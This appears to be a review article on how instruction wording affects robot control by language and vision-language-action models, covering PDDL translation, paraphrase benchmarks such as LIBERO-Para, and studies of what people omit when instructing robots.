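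A detailed route is also not automatically a good one. One prompt gave the robot a series of moves, ending with "Move to the bottom" and "Move to B". The model turned each line into one movement command. The robot reached all three checkpoints, but on the way to the last it cut diagonally across the grid and through an obstacle. A high-level goal would have let the model choose the route, and it might have avoided the obstacle.

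Engineering students are used to coordinates, so other people might write fewer usable routes. Both models are also out of date. Newer ones can probably complete the third task more often from a plain statement of the goal. If so, waypoints would start to help only on harder problems, but no one has repeated the study to check.

### Commands without numbers

Dicke's students could leave the route to the model because the map contained everything needed to work it out. But when a user gives a vague command such as "move the arm up", nothing in the robot's data determines how far up the user wants the arm to go.

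In an early test, Wang, Robbiani and Guo (2024, *LLM Granularity for On-the-Fly Robot Control*) connected the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to a seven-joint Sawyer robot arm. The model could call a function that moved the joints to given angles. In response to "move the arm up", it set all seven angles to zero. The arm had already moved when the model generated a question about how far up the user wanted it to go.

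The values near zero in Wang and colleagues' log are the joints' final positions, not the distances they moved. One joint swung by more than 60 degrees, which contradicts their description of these as small, cautious movements that help to avoid collisions. The command "move all joints to 0" left the arm in exactly the same pose. When the command was "rotate the base 90 degrees", however, the model sent the correct angle.

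In a second test, the model specified the position of the arm's end instead of the joint angles. For "Move the arm up", it set the target to a round-numbered point, (0, 0, 1), without keeping the arm's horizontal position, so the end rose by half a metre but also moved about half a metre sideways.

A TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had similar trouble. For "move back", the model set the speed to zero. For "move backward for 2 seconds", it chose a speed of one metre per second. When the command gave both speed and time (0.05 metres per second for 5 seconds), the model passed on the right values and the robot travelled about 21 of the intended 25 centimetres.

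These are a few commands given to a 2024 model, and they mainly show what such failures look like. A current model would probably keep the arm's horizontal position when told to move it up, but it would still have to guess how far to move it.

### Translating the request into a planning language

In the systems described so far, the language model writes the plan itself. It can instead translate the request into a formal description of the problem, usually in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and leave the planning to a conventional program. A PDDL description has a domain file, which defines the possible actions, and a problem file, which lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal.

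PDDL represents a situation as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts that must hold before the robot can perform it. Performing the action changes the set as follows:

new situation = (old situation − facts the action makes false) ∪ facts the action makes true

Suppose block b1 is on the table, nothing is on top of it, and the robot's arm is empty. The robot can pick up b1 only when all three facts are true. Picking it up makes them all false and makes one new fact true, that the arm is holding b1. A planning program searches for a series of actions that leads from the starting situation to one where every fact in the goal is true.

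A sound planner only returns plans that solve the problem described in the files, so any error in the translation produces a correct plan for the wrong problem. The second behaviour tree had the same difficulty.

Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, measured how often this happens. They compared each model's problem file with a correct one by a method that recognises different ways of writing the same problem. With the domain file in the prompt, 94.4% of GPT-4o's problem files had a solution, but only 24.8% described the task in the prompt. A test that only checked whether the planner found a plan would have missed most of the errors. (Many were technical, because the models kept adding a PDDL feature called typing that the supplied domain files didn't use.)

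Planetarium also compares explicit task descriptions, which list the facts one by one (such as "b1 is on the table"), with abstract ones, which summarise them. In one example, the abstract version gives the goal as turning each stack of blocks upside down, while the explicit version lists where every block should end up. Zuo and colleagues found abstract descriptions particularly hard for the models.

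In the stacking example, both versions contain enough information to determine the answer, but the abstract one leaves the model to work out the individual facts. This makes the comparison a cleaner test of phrasing than most comparisons between short and detailed prompts. It isn't perfectly clean, because in another example the abstract instruction is to gather all the balls in one room, while the explicit one specifies the room.

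*On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) tested descriptions closer to the way people talk. The model wrote both PDDL files from a description in one of three styles. The most formal style was almost a word-for-word translation of PDDL and listed every precondition and effect. The middle style used ordinary sentences but still explained each rule, including what it means for a block to be "clear". The most natural style gave general rules, for example that the arm can move "one block at a time".

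On the block-stacking problems, every model did worse as the descriptions became more natural. Huang and Zhang suggest that formal descriptions are easier to convert because they already have the structure of PDDL, and that natural ones leave out facts people take for granted. For example, a natural description may not mention that a hand holding a block is no longer empty. Without that fact, a planner could have the robot pick up a second block with the same hand. The style and the stated information therefore changed together, as in the MinionsLLM prompts, so we can't tell from the overall drop how much each contributed.

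The study also changed the vocabulary alone, replacing the names of all objects, properties and actions in the most formal descriptions with nonsense words. Translation into PDDL still led to correct plans for 70 of 100 problems, compared with 60 for GPT-4o with the normal words. When the model wrote the plan directly, it solved 33 problems with the normal words and none with the nonsense words. Unfamiliar words did not harm the translation as long as the description stated every rule, but direct planning seems to have depended on familiar words.

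The models in both studies are old, and newer systems get close to 100% on some standard planning problems. It is unclear whether they would do as well with everyday requests. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) describes much of the available test data as relatively formal and close in structure to the PDDL that models should produce from it. It calls testing on informal and underspecified descriptions a natural next step.

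Some everyday requests have no correct translation, because the domain file lacks the necessary concepts or the goal is impossible. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) reports that models wrote goals for such requests anyway, even though the prompt warned that some might not be fully expressible. If the planner then finds a plan for the substitute goal, the robot will carry it out, and the user may not learn that the original request was impossible.

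## When a model turns the words directly into movement

When a model controls a robot's arm directly, it produces no plan for researchers to inspect. They instead measure the effect of phrasing by running the same scene many times with different wordings of the instruction and counting how often the robot completes the task. Simulators make it practical to repeat this thousands of times, so nearly all the evidence comes from simulated robots.

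### Building a VLA

Most vision-language-action models (VLAs) start out as vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. In a vision-language model, an adapter converts the output of an image encoder into vectors that a language model can process along with the words. Developers then add a way of producing movements so that the model can control a robot. *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual designs.

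OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, represents movements as tokens. It divides the range of each part of a movement, such as how far the gripper moves left or right, into 256 bins, and predicts a bin the same way it would predict the next word. Physical Intelligence's models π0 and π0.5 instead use a separate network, called an action expert, that receives the language model's internal vectors. The action expert starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short series of movements.

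The developers then train the model on demonstrations. Each one is a recording of a robot doing a task, often with a person steering it, together with a written command. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's movements resemble the recorded ones. The people who collected these recordings mostly wanted variety in objects and scenes, and the commands are very repetitive, as Wanna and colleagues found when they counted them:

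| Dataset | Commands | Different commands | Different words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 79 |
| Alpaca (requests for training chatbots) | 53,000 | 52,996 | 18,141 |

Much of the repetition comes from recording many attempts at the same command, but the vocabulary is also small. A typical RT-1 command is "move sponge near orange can". RT-1's 49-word vocabulary includes "sponge" and "jalapeno" but none of the words in "Go grab a good part". Fewer than 2% of commands in the robot datasets contain a negation or a condition.

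Some objects also appear with only a few actions. RT-1 often pairs "banana" with "pick" and never with "move". Wanna and colleagues suspect that a model trained on such data could learn to ignore the command, since the object alone is almost enough to predict the action. They analysed only the text and did not train any models to test this.

Before using a VLA in a particular setting, developers usually fine-tune it on demonstrations from that setting, which narrows the language further. LIBERO, the standard simulated benchmark, groups its tabletop tasks into suites. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that each OpenVLA version released for LIBERO was fine-tuned on exactly ten sentences, one per task. The standard test uses the same ten sentences, called the canonical instructions, character for character. A high score on it is therefore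 no evidence that the model can handle any other wording.

### Swings from a single word

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for pairs of phrasings that differed by one edit but had very different success rates. In one LIBERO task, π0.5 turned on the stove in all 50 attempts when the instruction was "switch on the stove", but only once when it was "switch on the hot plate".

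Other edits had smaller effects, though still large ones. Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0.5's performance by 56 percentage points and π0's by 19. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised performance by 44 points, which suggests that the models respond more to particular tokens than to their meaning. Generic words such as "can", "drink" and "thing" usually did worse than an object's everyday name.

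Adding detail could help or hurt. π0 succeeded 69% of the time with "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" and 8% without "purple". On another task, describing the eggplant as "purple" lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points. The most ordinary phrase wasn't always the best either. On one task, π0.5 succeeded every time with "fire up the stove" and 6% of the time with "turn on the stove".

Watts and Cui deliberately searched for these extreme cases. A language model used earlier results to propose promising phrases, and the researchers kept those with a statistically significant gap. They didn't correct for multiple comparisons. They tested 426 pairs for π0.5, so about 21 would be expected to pass the 0.05 threshold by chance.

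The stove result is too large to be chance, since 50 successes against one gives a z of about 9.8, but some of the smaller swings could easily be. Among tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning set, 44% of the pairs showed a significant swing of at least 18 points. Outside the set only 5% did, which is about what chance would produce.

Some of the edits also made the instruction ambiguous. A LIBERO scene contains several objects, and a general noun such as "bottle" may fit more than one of them. Watts and Cui removed eight of the 23 significant sets of phrases for π0.5 because the ambiguous wording had lost, so the robot might have had trouble choosing between objects. They kept the sets where the ambiguous wording won. (Even "hot plate" isn't a perfect synonym for "stove", and some LIBERO scenes with a stove also contain an ordinary plate. A person looking at the table would still know what to switch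 on.)

### The best and worst ways to ask

Single edits show how large the effect can be, but not how much it matters across many tasks. Watts and Cui therefore also compared canonical instructions with convoluted, overly complicated versions of the same requests, and with the best phrasing they could find for each task. These are the success rates of π0.5:

| Phrasing | 10 tasks in the fine-tuning set | 18 tasks outside it |
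|---|---|---|
| Best found | 99% | 66% |
| Canonical | 97% | 52% |
| Convoluted | 47% | 48% |

Convoluted phrasing halved success on familiar tasks and made no measurable difference on unfamiliar ones. Watts and Cui suggest that the model uses language only where fine-tuning has taught it to. But the best phrasing raised success on the unfamiliar tasks by 14 points, so wording had some effect on those too.

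Ordinary rewordings did much less harm than convoluted ones. In another test on ten tasks it had been fine-tuned on, π0.5 succeeded 93.6% of the time when a language model had reworded the instructions as a person might.

π0 was more sensitive. Watts and Cui tested it on copies of real tabletop setups in a simulator called SIMPLER, with 12 tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate. It succeeded 36.1% of the time with canonical instructions, 24.5% with convoluted ones and 23.0% with wordings by ordinary people. The developers of this version had already fine-tuned it on rewordings of each task to make it less sensitive. (Watts and Cui recovered part of the loss with rules for rewriting requests.)

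To see how much better π0 could do with ideal wording, they defined the headroom of a task as:

headroom = success with the best phrasing − success with the canonical instruction

The search for the best phrasing ran in three rounds. In each, a model wrote 16 rewordings, the simulator tested each one 36 times, and the scores guided the next round. The top score in such a search is usually partly luck, so Watts and Cui measured the winning phrasing again, including on six arrangements of the objects not used in the selection, and found the same headroom on those six.

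With canonical instructions, π0 scored 21 points higher on familiar tasks than on unfamiliar ones. With the best phrasing for each task, the gap shrank to 3 points. Watts and Cui conclude that phrasing accounts for much of the apparent inability to cope with new tasks.

Watts and Cui counted a task as familiar if every noun in its canonical instruction appeared in the training commands. They had therefore sorted the tasks by vocabulary, which makes the result less surprising, since better wording could be expected to help most where the words were new. There were also only five familiar tasks and seven unfamiliar ones. Still, π0 evidently had the motor skills for many tasks that it failed with the canonical instruction. Users can't easily find the right words, though, since the search took more than 1,700 simulated attempts per task.

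### Thousands of paraphrases

*LIBERO-Para* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested paraphrases more systematically, using 4,092 variations on the ten instructions of LIBERO's Goal suite. Every task in that suite starts from the same scene, so only the instruction identifies the task. The variations changed how the instruction named the object ("the cooktop" for "the stove"), how it expressed the action ("I need the stove turned on"), or both.

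All seven VLA versions tested scored lower than they had on the canonical instructions. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 had the smallest drop, 22.8 points, from 98.8% to 76.0%. VLA-Adapter started with almost the same score, 98.2%, but fell 51.9 points to 46.3%.

Renaming objects lowered the success rate the most. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA, succeeded 90.0% of the time when the instruction kept the original nouns and 41.7% when it used synonyms. Kim and colleagues point out that a robot at a table has only a few possible actions, and an object such as a stove allows even fewer, so the model can often get the action right from the object alone. Object names vary far more, and the training data tends to use one name for each object. Training OpenVLA-OFT on four times as many tasks didn't help, presumably because adding tasks doesn't necessarily add new names for the same object.

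Indirect requests also lowered success, from an average of 82.7% when the action wording was unchanged to around 48% for questions and hints. Some of those are doubtful paraphrases. The benchmark counts "Is the stove heating up?" and "The stove is still off" as requests to turn on the stove, but a robot that left the stove alone after the question might have interpreted the question correctly.

Kim and colleagues also introduced a score called PRIDE, which gives more credit for success with wordings further from the original. Its measure of distance is:

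distance = 1 − (½ × keyword similarity + ½ × structural similarity)

Keyword similarity compares the meanings of the main words, and structural similarity depends on how many changes it takes to turn one sentence's grammatical structure into the other's. VLA-Adapter scored 36.1 on PRIDE, below its plain success rate of 46.3%, so it succeeded more often on the easier paraphrases. For π0.5 the two figures were closer, at 65.4 and 71.4%.

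Li and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on the same ten tasks with paraphrases that kept the names of the objects. Its success rate fell by 10.4 points, compared with about 33 in LIBERO-Para. The smaller drop fits the idea that the model has trouble mainly with changes to nouns.

The original OpenVLA was more fragile, losing 36.8 points with the same paraphrases. In LIBERO's Spatial suite, it lost 14.8 points with synonyms for some of the words, 28.8 with typos and unusual capitals, and 48.0 with a different sentence structure. A member of Li's team judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases changed the task, although a language model had approved them all. Excluding those 78 made little difference to the results.

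#### A wider comparison

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, compared six newer or more widely used systems on LIBERO and LIBERO-Para. They ran each test three times and didn't train any system on the paraphrases:

| System | Canonical instructions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 82.2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 75.7% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 97.9% | 74.3% |
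| π0.5 | 96.5% | 71.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 70.5% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 51.2% |

The systems score within 1.6 points of each other on the canonical instructions but 31 points apart on the paraphrases. Someone choosing a robot model by its standard score would not see this difference. Cosmos Policy and FastWAM are world-action models, which also learn from video how scenes change over time, but this evidently didn't make FastWAM robust to rewording.

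Wang and colleagues accept only GR00T-N1.7, π0.5 and FastWAM for strict comparisons, because their tests of the other three systems didn't yet meet the same standard of evidence. Scores on paraphrases still differ by up to 23 points among those three.

The choice of paraphrases also affects the ranking. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) introduced another set of rewritten instructions in a broader test that also varies lighting, camera position and other conditions. According to *OFlow* (2026), the rewrites add irrelevant distractions, describe things through common-sense knowledge or change the chain of reasoning. The six systems averaged 84.3% on these rewrites, compared with 70.9% on LIBERO-Para. Cosmos Policy ranked second of the six on the LIBERO-Plus rewrites but fifth on LIBERO-Para, so a claim that a model is "robust to language" needs to specify which kinds of paraphrase it was tested on.

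### Where the instruction goes wrong

Kim and colleagues also examined how the robots failed. For each task, they averaged the paths of the successful attempts and measured how far each failed attempt strayed from that average. Depending on the model, between 79.5% and 95.5% of the failures followed a clearly different path. They concluded that the models had failed to identify the task, since a robot attempting the right task but executing it badly would have stayed close to the average path.

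A robot arm may set off in the wrong direction because the language part of the model misreads the instruction or because the action part misuses a correct reading. The arm's path alone can't show which happened. Yin and Zhang (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*.

The researchers first compared the movements a model proposed for a paraphrase with those it proposed for each of the ten canonical instructions in the same scene. If paraphrasing had removed all information about the task, the closest match would be the right one about 10% of the time. It was right 94.1% of the time for π0.5, 67.5% for VLA-Adapter and 51.6% for SmolVLA, a compact model. All three models' movements therefore still carried some information about the correct task, though those of the two smaller models were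 often closest to the movements for a different task.

Yin and Zhang then intervened inside VLA-Adapter, which has a separate action network. They gave the model a paraphrase, but replaced what the language model passed to the last block of the action network with what it passes for the canonical instruction. Success rose from 60% to 96%. They regard this as proof that the correct task survives in the language model. But the replacement itself contained the correct task, so the model might have recovered even if the language model had lost the task when processing the paraphrase. The experiment does show that the difference between the two outputs caused most of the failures.

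A further experiment is better evidence that the information survives paraphrasing. Using eight of the tasks, Yin and Zhang estimated 32 directions in which paraphrasing tends to shift the language model's output. They then removed the parts of the output along those directions for the other two tasks. This almost halved the gap between the movements for paraphrases and for canonical instructions, whereas removing 32 random directions had no such effect. In 20 full attempts, success rose from 55% to 90%. Because Yin and Zhang added nothing from the canonical instructions, the paraphrased outputs must already have contained enough information to do the task.

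On this account, the language part may represent the right task for both "hot plate" and "stove", but with slightly different vectors. The action part has learned from only one of those vectors and responds badly to the other. The image adds to the problem, because VLA-Adapter's language model processes it together with the instruction. Success on LIBERO-Para rose from 46.8% to 61.6% when Yin and Zhang gave the language model a fixed dummy image while the rest of the system still received the real one.

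These internal experiments involved only VLA-Adapter. They also don't rule out real misreadings, because in about a third of the cases in the matching test, the model's movements were closest to those for another task.

### What robot training does to language ability

Vision-language models can usually handle synonyms and indirect descriptions, so the weakness of VLAs may mean that robot training damages that ability. To investigate, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks, in *From Intention to Execution*. They recorded whether the robot completed each task and also what they call intention, which is whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object.

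The table shows what happened when they replaced the verbs in the instructions with less common wordings:

| Model | Reached the correct object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 100% → 52.1% | 39.6% → 29.2% |
| Magma | 96.5% → 90.6% | 29.2% → 27.1% |
| π0 | 99.0% → 88.9% | 47.6% → 38.5% |
| π0, fine-tuned on rewordings | 98.6% → 98.6% | 56.6% → 45.1% |

The last row is for the version of π0 that Watts and Cui later tested. With the new verbs, it reached the correct object as often as before but completed the task less often. This supports Yin and Zhang's view that a model can identify the right task from the words and still carry it out badly. SpatialVLA went to the right object only about half the time, so its problem began earlier.

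The intention measure is easy to satisfy, though, because the original SIMPLER scenes contain only the object to pick up and the place to put it, so the gripper has little else to approach. The measure also doesn't cover whether the model correctly identified where to put the object.

Other changes were harder to handle. When the instruction described an object by its appearance, such as "a purple object" instead of an eggplant, the success rate of the same version of π0 fell from 70.5% to 41.3%. Adding a negation about an irrelevant object lowered its success rate from 55.2% to 33.0%, which is unsurprising because the training commands rarely contain negations.

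Common-sense descriptions caused problems mainly when the scene contained another object that the description could suggest. When the instruction called the carrot a rabbit's favourite vegetable, the models usually still moved toward it, although they completed the task less often. When a toy rabbit was also on the table, some of the models moved the wrong object much more often.

Fang and colleagues conclude that robot training fails to preserve the original model's language ability. They asked PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0, about similar instructions and objects, and it showed considerable understanding. But they looked at only a few examples, and answering a question about a carrot is easier than picking it up. Magma's results may also support their conclusion. Its developers trained it on ordinary vision-language tasks alongside the robot data, and its success rate fell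 the least when the verbs changed, though it was also the lowest to begin with.

Damage to the language part doesn't seem to be the whole problem. Preserving what the language model knows doesn't help much if the action part has learned to respond to only one way of expressing it. Kim and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 whose vision-language part stayed frozen during fine-tuning on LIBERO. It fell from 78.6% on canonical instructions to 39.1% on paraphrases, a bigger drop than the ordinary version's. The frozen part had already been through earlier robot training, so some damage could have happened then. VLA-Adapter's design also changes its language model very little, yet it had the largest drop in LIBERO-Para.

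### When a model ignores the instruction

*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx" or a random string of letters, and the robot still reached for the salad dressing along nearly the same path. The model behaved almost as if it ignored the instruction, and a model that did ignore it would pass any paraphrase test in which the task could be inferred from the scene.

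The robot also ignored much of what was in front of it. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the salad dressing for a can of alphabet soup, it grasped the soup, and when they took the bottle away, it grasped at the empty space. They describe the models' apparent stability under rewording as illusory and attribute it to memorised movements. (Their paper is inconsistent on this point, because its introduction describes the same models as severely sensitive to paraphrasing.)

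LIBERO-Plus reached a similar conclusion. According to Watts and Cui, its ten models lost between 14 and 50 points when instructions were rewritten, but much of their remaining robustness seemed to come from ignoring the instruction. LIBERO-Plus also tested blank instructions and concluded that fine-tuned VLAs "degenerate into vision-action models".

Blank or meaningless text is an imperfect test, because a model may use the words when they make sense and fall back on a habit when they don't. Li and colleagues therefore gave each model a perfectly normal instruction for a different task in the same suite, while still scoring it on the original task. Any success under those conditions couldn't have come from following the instruction. They calculated:

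language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

The original OpenVLA succeeded 85.6% of the time on the Spatial suite with the right instruction and 2.4% with the wrong one, so its language share was (85.6 − 2.4) / 85.6, or 97%. This is an upper limit on how much of its success needed the instruction, since a wrong instruction can also make the robot fail where it would have succeeded with no instruction.

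OpenVLA-OFT's language share depended almost entirely on the suite. In the Object suite, the model retrieved the right item 96% of the time even when the instruction named another one, and its language share was 2%. Each scene in that suite is distinctive enough to identify the task. In the Goal suite, where all ten tasks use the same scene, the model never succeeded with the wrong instruction, so its language share was 100%. The claim that "VLAs ignore language" can therefore be true or false of the same model, depending on whether the scene alone identifies the task.

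OpenVLA-OFT's success in the Object suite barely depended on the words, so rewording the instructions could hardly have lowered it, and the drop was almost zero. For π0.5 in the same suite, the language share was 67%, and paraphrasing still did not measurably lower its success. The π0.5 result is much better evidence that a model can follow an instruction in more than one wording.

In the Goal suite, where the models had to use the instruction, paraphrasing removed 7% of π0.5's success and 10% of OpenVLA-OFT's, compared with 48% of the original OpenVLA's. The two stronger models followed most of the rewordings, but these paraphrases kept the names of the objects. OpenVLA-OFT had an extra camera on the robot's wrist and data about the arm's position, so its advantage over the original OpenVLA may not come only from handling language better.

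## How people instruct robots and what the robots cannot fill in

Researchers and language models wrote most of the rewordings in the robot tests described so far. How much the weaknesses seen in those tests matter in practice depends on what people say when they choose their own words.

### Requests in people's own words

In *At Your Command!*, Weigelt, Steurer and Tichy (2020) asked 870 people to teach a humanoid kitchen robot new skills by typing instructions. The skills were greeting someone, making coffee, serving drinks and setting a table for two. About 70% of the participants had no programming experience. The researchers told participants to write as if speaking to the robot and to make clear that they were teaching it something new, and showed them two sample answers for a different skill.

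Of the 3,168 usable answers, 37% listed actions without clearly naming the skill they made up. One read "Look directly at the person. Wave your hand. Say 'hello'." A robot could carry this out immediately, but it would have no name to store the actions under, so it couldn't link them to a later request to greet a visitor. Weigelt and colleagues counted doubtful cases as lists without a named skill, which may make the 37% a little high. But both sample answers named the skill, and without them even more people might have left the name out.

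Some participants gave the steps in the wrong order. One told the robot to make coffee by pressing the machine's red button before putting a cup under the spout. A person would know to put the cup there first.

Often people don't indicate the order at all. Li and Porfirio (2026), in *Distill*, had 61 people describe a task for a hospital robot. When the researchers set the goals, 76.7% of participants used words such as "then" or "next". When participants chose their own task, only 22.6% did, although 80.6% still gave several steps. Someone who writes "deliver the medication and grab the linens" may or may not care which comes first. (Li and Porfirio ran the two versions one after the other and didn't assign people at random, so the freedom to choose may not explain the whole difference.)

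The same people included unnecessary steps when they built a plan from a menu of actions. For example, they told the robot to go to the medicine before picking it up, which it would have done anyway. In the group that chose its own tasks, software that removed such steps cut the average plan from 5.9 actions to 3.1, and the participants put few of them back. An unnecessary step can do harm if the situation changes. A robot told to go to a patient's room before delivering medication may walk past the patient in the corridor.

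Lukin, Pollard and colleagues (2018) studied spoken instructions to a robot in *Consequences and Factors of Stylistic Differences in Human-Robot Dialogue*. Twenty people explored a building through a remote robot, using a map and photographs they could request. They had a list of the robot's abilities but no sample commands. A hidden experimenter interpreted their words and chose the robot's replies, so the study measured how clearly people gave instructions rather than how well a machine understood them.

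The researchers recorded a miscommunication whenever the robot had to ask for clarification or reply that it couldn't comply. This happened with 8% of instructions that contained one action, such as "take a picture", and 18% of those that contained several, such as "face your starting position and send a picture". If each action has an 8% chance of causing trouble, and the chances are independent, then for an instruction with n actions:

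chance of a miscommunication = 1 − 0.92ⁿ

This gives 15% for two actions and 22% for three. The observed 18% is between them, so people were probably about as clear about each action when they combined several, but there were more actions to misunderstand.

Miscommunication also rose with the number of words. But longer instructions usually contained more actions, and Lukin and colleagues tested the two effects separately, so the extra words may not have caused the increase. Combining actions in one instruction can even help the robot. If a user asks it to go through the door and photograph the chair, it can choose the door with a chair behind it.

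The tersest user averaged 4 words per instruction, and the wordiest averaged 15. The overall average rose from 6.1 words in the training session to 8.1 in the last session, perhaps because people grew more confident or because the later tasks were harder.

Chatbot users seem to be leaving more out of their prompts. In *How to Do Things with Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. They classed a request as indirect if it contained neither a command nor a question seeking information, and the share of these requests rose from 34.3% to 41.7%. The most familiar form, "Can you translate this song?", became rarer. The growth came mainly from fragments such as "to English" and from text pasted in with no instruction, which together rose from 8% of all requests to 17%.

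Among prompts that requested a task rather than information, the share that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%. Some of these prompts relied on earlier messages in the conversation, but the share also fell in opening prompts, from 67.6% to 55.4%. Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much the system can infer. But the people using ChatGPT also changed between 2023 and 2025, and the sample contains only conversations that users chose to share publicly. A preliminary sample from online forums about prompting showed the opposite trend.

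A robot has less room than a chatbot to guess what a user wants. A chatbot that receives an essay with no instruction can offer corrections, and little is lost if the user wanted a summary.

### What 750 instructions left out

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured what people leave out of instructions and how well robots perform without it. Fifty students with no experience of operating robots watched videos of a simulated robot completing 15 tasks. For each video, the students wrote what they would naturally say to another person to get the same thing done, which produced 750 instructions.

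To compare the instructions, Xu and Wu divided each task into steps and each step into three components: an action, an object and a destination. They then calculated three ratios:

coverage = components expressed in any form / (3 × number of steps)

groundedness = components stated directly / (3 × number of steps)

decomposition = steps described separately / number of steps

Suppose the task is to put a banana and an apple in a bowl. It has two steps and therefore six components. The instruction "Put the fruit in the bowl" directly states the action and the destination for both steps, which makes four components. "The fruit" covers the other two, but the robot has to look at the table to find out which objects are fruit. The instruction also describes both steps as one. The ratios are:

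coverage = 6/6 = 1

groundedness = 4/6 ≈ 0.67

decomposition = 1/2 = 0.5

"Put the banana in the bowl, then put the apple in the bowl" would score 1 on all three measures. "The fruit should be in the bowl" leaves out the action, so its coverage would drop to 0.67 and its groundedness to 0.33.

These are the students' averages:

| Steps in the task | Words | Coverage | Groundedness | Decomposition |
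|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Two | 12.7 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Three or more | 15.8 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The longest tasks had at least three times as many steps as the shortest, but their instructions were less than twice as long. People still mentioned most of what mattered, but they stopped naming each object and rarely described the steps one by one. The decomposition score for these tasks was only 0.21. An instruction that describes the whole job at once still counts as one step, so a three-step task cannot score below 0.33. The longest tasks must therefore have averaged about five steps or more, and most people must have described them in one or two phrases.

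How much people compressed an instruction also depended on the task. When no common rule covered the steps, 63% of instructions listed them separately, compared with only 12% when there was a rule, such as putting all the black objects in the bin. For jobs with an obvious purpose, such as clearing up toys, 55% of instructions gave only the purpose or a preference.

That makes it hard to say how much of the compression came from the number of steps. The only three tasks without a common rule or purpose involved a banana and a Rubik's cube, so every task with three or more steps offered a shortcut. People might list every item in a long job of unrelated errands. The students may also have left out steps because they were first asked what they thought "the human user wanted to accomplish".

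### What each omission costs

Xu and Wu then tested how well robot models coped with such instructions, using the 120 simulated tabletop tasks in *RoboLab* (2026). They focused on a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, a collection of robot demonstrations. For comparison, they built a full command for each task that named every action, object and destination and listed every step. The wording followed common patterns in DROID's commands, so it should have suited the model.

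The robot received sentences written by a language model instead of the students' own, each leaving out a particular kind of information. When 20 other people tried to pick the human-written sentence from matched pairs, they were right 52.8% of the time, hardly better than guessing. An inspector judged that 96.0% of the generated sentences fitted the task, but only 90.6% did for tasks with an obvious purpose, so a few of the failures on those tasks may come from bad instructions.

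With full commands, π0.5 succeeded 38.0% of the time. That average combines about 51% on the 64 one-step tasks with 23.5% on the 56 longer ones. The last two columns of the table are in percentages and percentage points:

| Change to the command | Example | Success with the full command → changed command | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object or place described, not named | "Put the yellow fruit in the container" | 38.0 → 35.2 | 2.8 |
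| Only the outcome stated | "The banana should be in the bowl" | 38.0 → 33.5 | 4.5 |
| Objects grouped under one verb | "Put the yellow mug and bowl in the left bin" | 23.5 → 15.9 | 7.6 |
| Steps described collectively | "Put all the fruit in the bowl" | 23.5 → 13.1 | 10.4 |
| References missing | "Put the yellow mug and the blue cup away" | 38.0 → 26.9 | 11.1 |
| Only the intent stated | "I need room on this table" | 38.0 → 22.8 | 15.2 |

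The camera images help the model fill in the simplest omissions. If there is one yellow fruit on the table, the model can find it, and if the banana should be in the bowl, there are few ways to get it there. But "I need room on this table" doesn't specify which objects to move or where to put them, and the images may not make that clear either.

Grouped and collective commands only make sense when a task has several steps, so Xu and Wu compared them with the model's 23.5% success rate on longer tasks. Collective wording caused the largest proportional drop in success, 44%, compared with 40% for commands that stated only the intent.

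The 10.4-point drop with collective commands is uncertain because the 23.5% success rate covers all 56 longer tasks, while collective commands were possible for only 50. The other six probably include the tasks with the banana and the Rubik's cube, which have only two objects and may be easier than average. If π0.5 succeeded on those six twice as often as on the longer tasks overall, the drop on the other 50 would be about 7.6 points. Some of that drop may also come from difficulty finding the objects. Xu and Wu gave some collective commands a groundedness of 1.00, although a phrase like "all the yellow objects" leaves the robot to work out which ones are meant.

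The 2.8-point drop from using descriptions has the opposite problem, because some of the wording changes were tiny. In one example from the study, "the left bin" counts as a direct reference and "the bin on the left" as a description, though the robot has to look at the scene in both cases.

Xu and Wu also tested π0-FAST, a relative of π0, and Cosmos3-Edge, a world-action model. They fitted a formula for each of the three models:

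cost = a × missing components + b × components to resolve from the scene + c × steps not described separately

Each missing component lowered performance by 3.6 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on the model. Each component that the robot had to resolve from the scene lowered it by only 1.0 to 1.6 points, and each step not described separately lowered it by 4.4 to 5.2. "Put the fruit in the bowl" leaves two objects to resolve and merges two steps into one, so the formula predicts a loss of roughly 6 to 8 points compared with the full command. This estimate is based on an average across many tasks and won't be accurate for every one.

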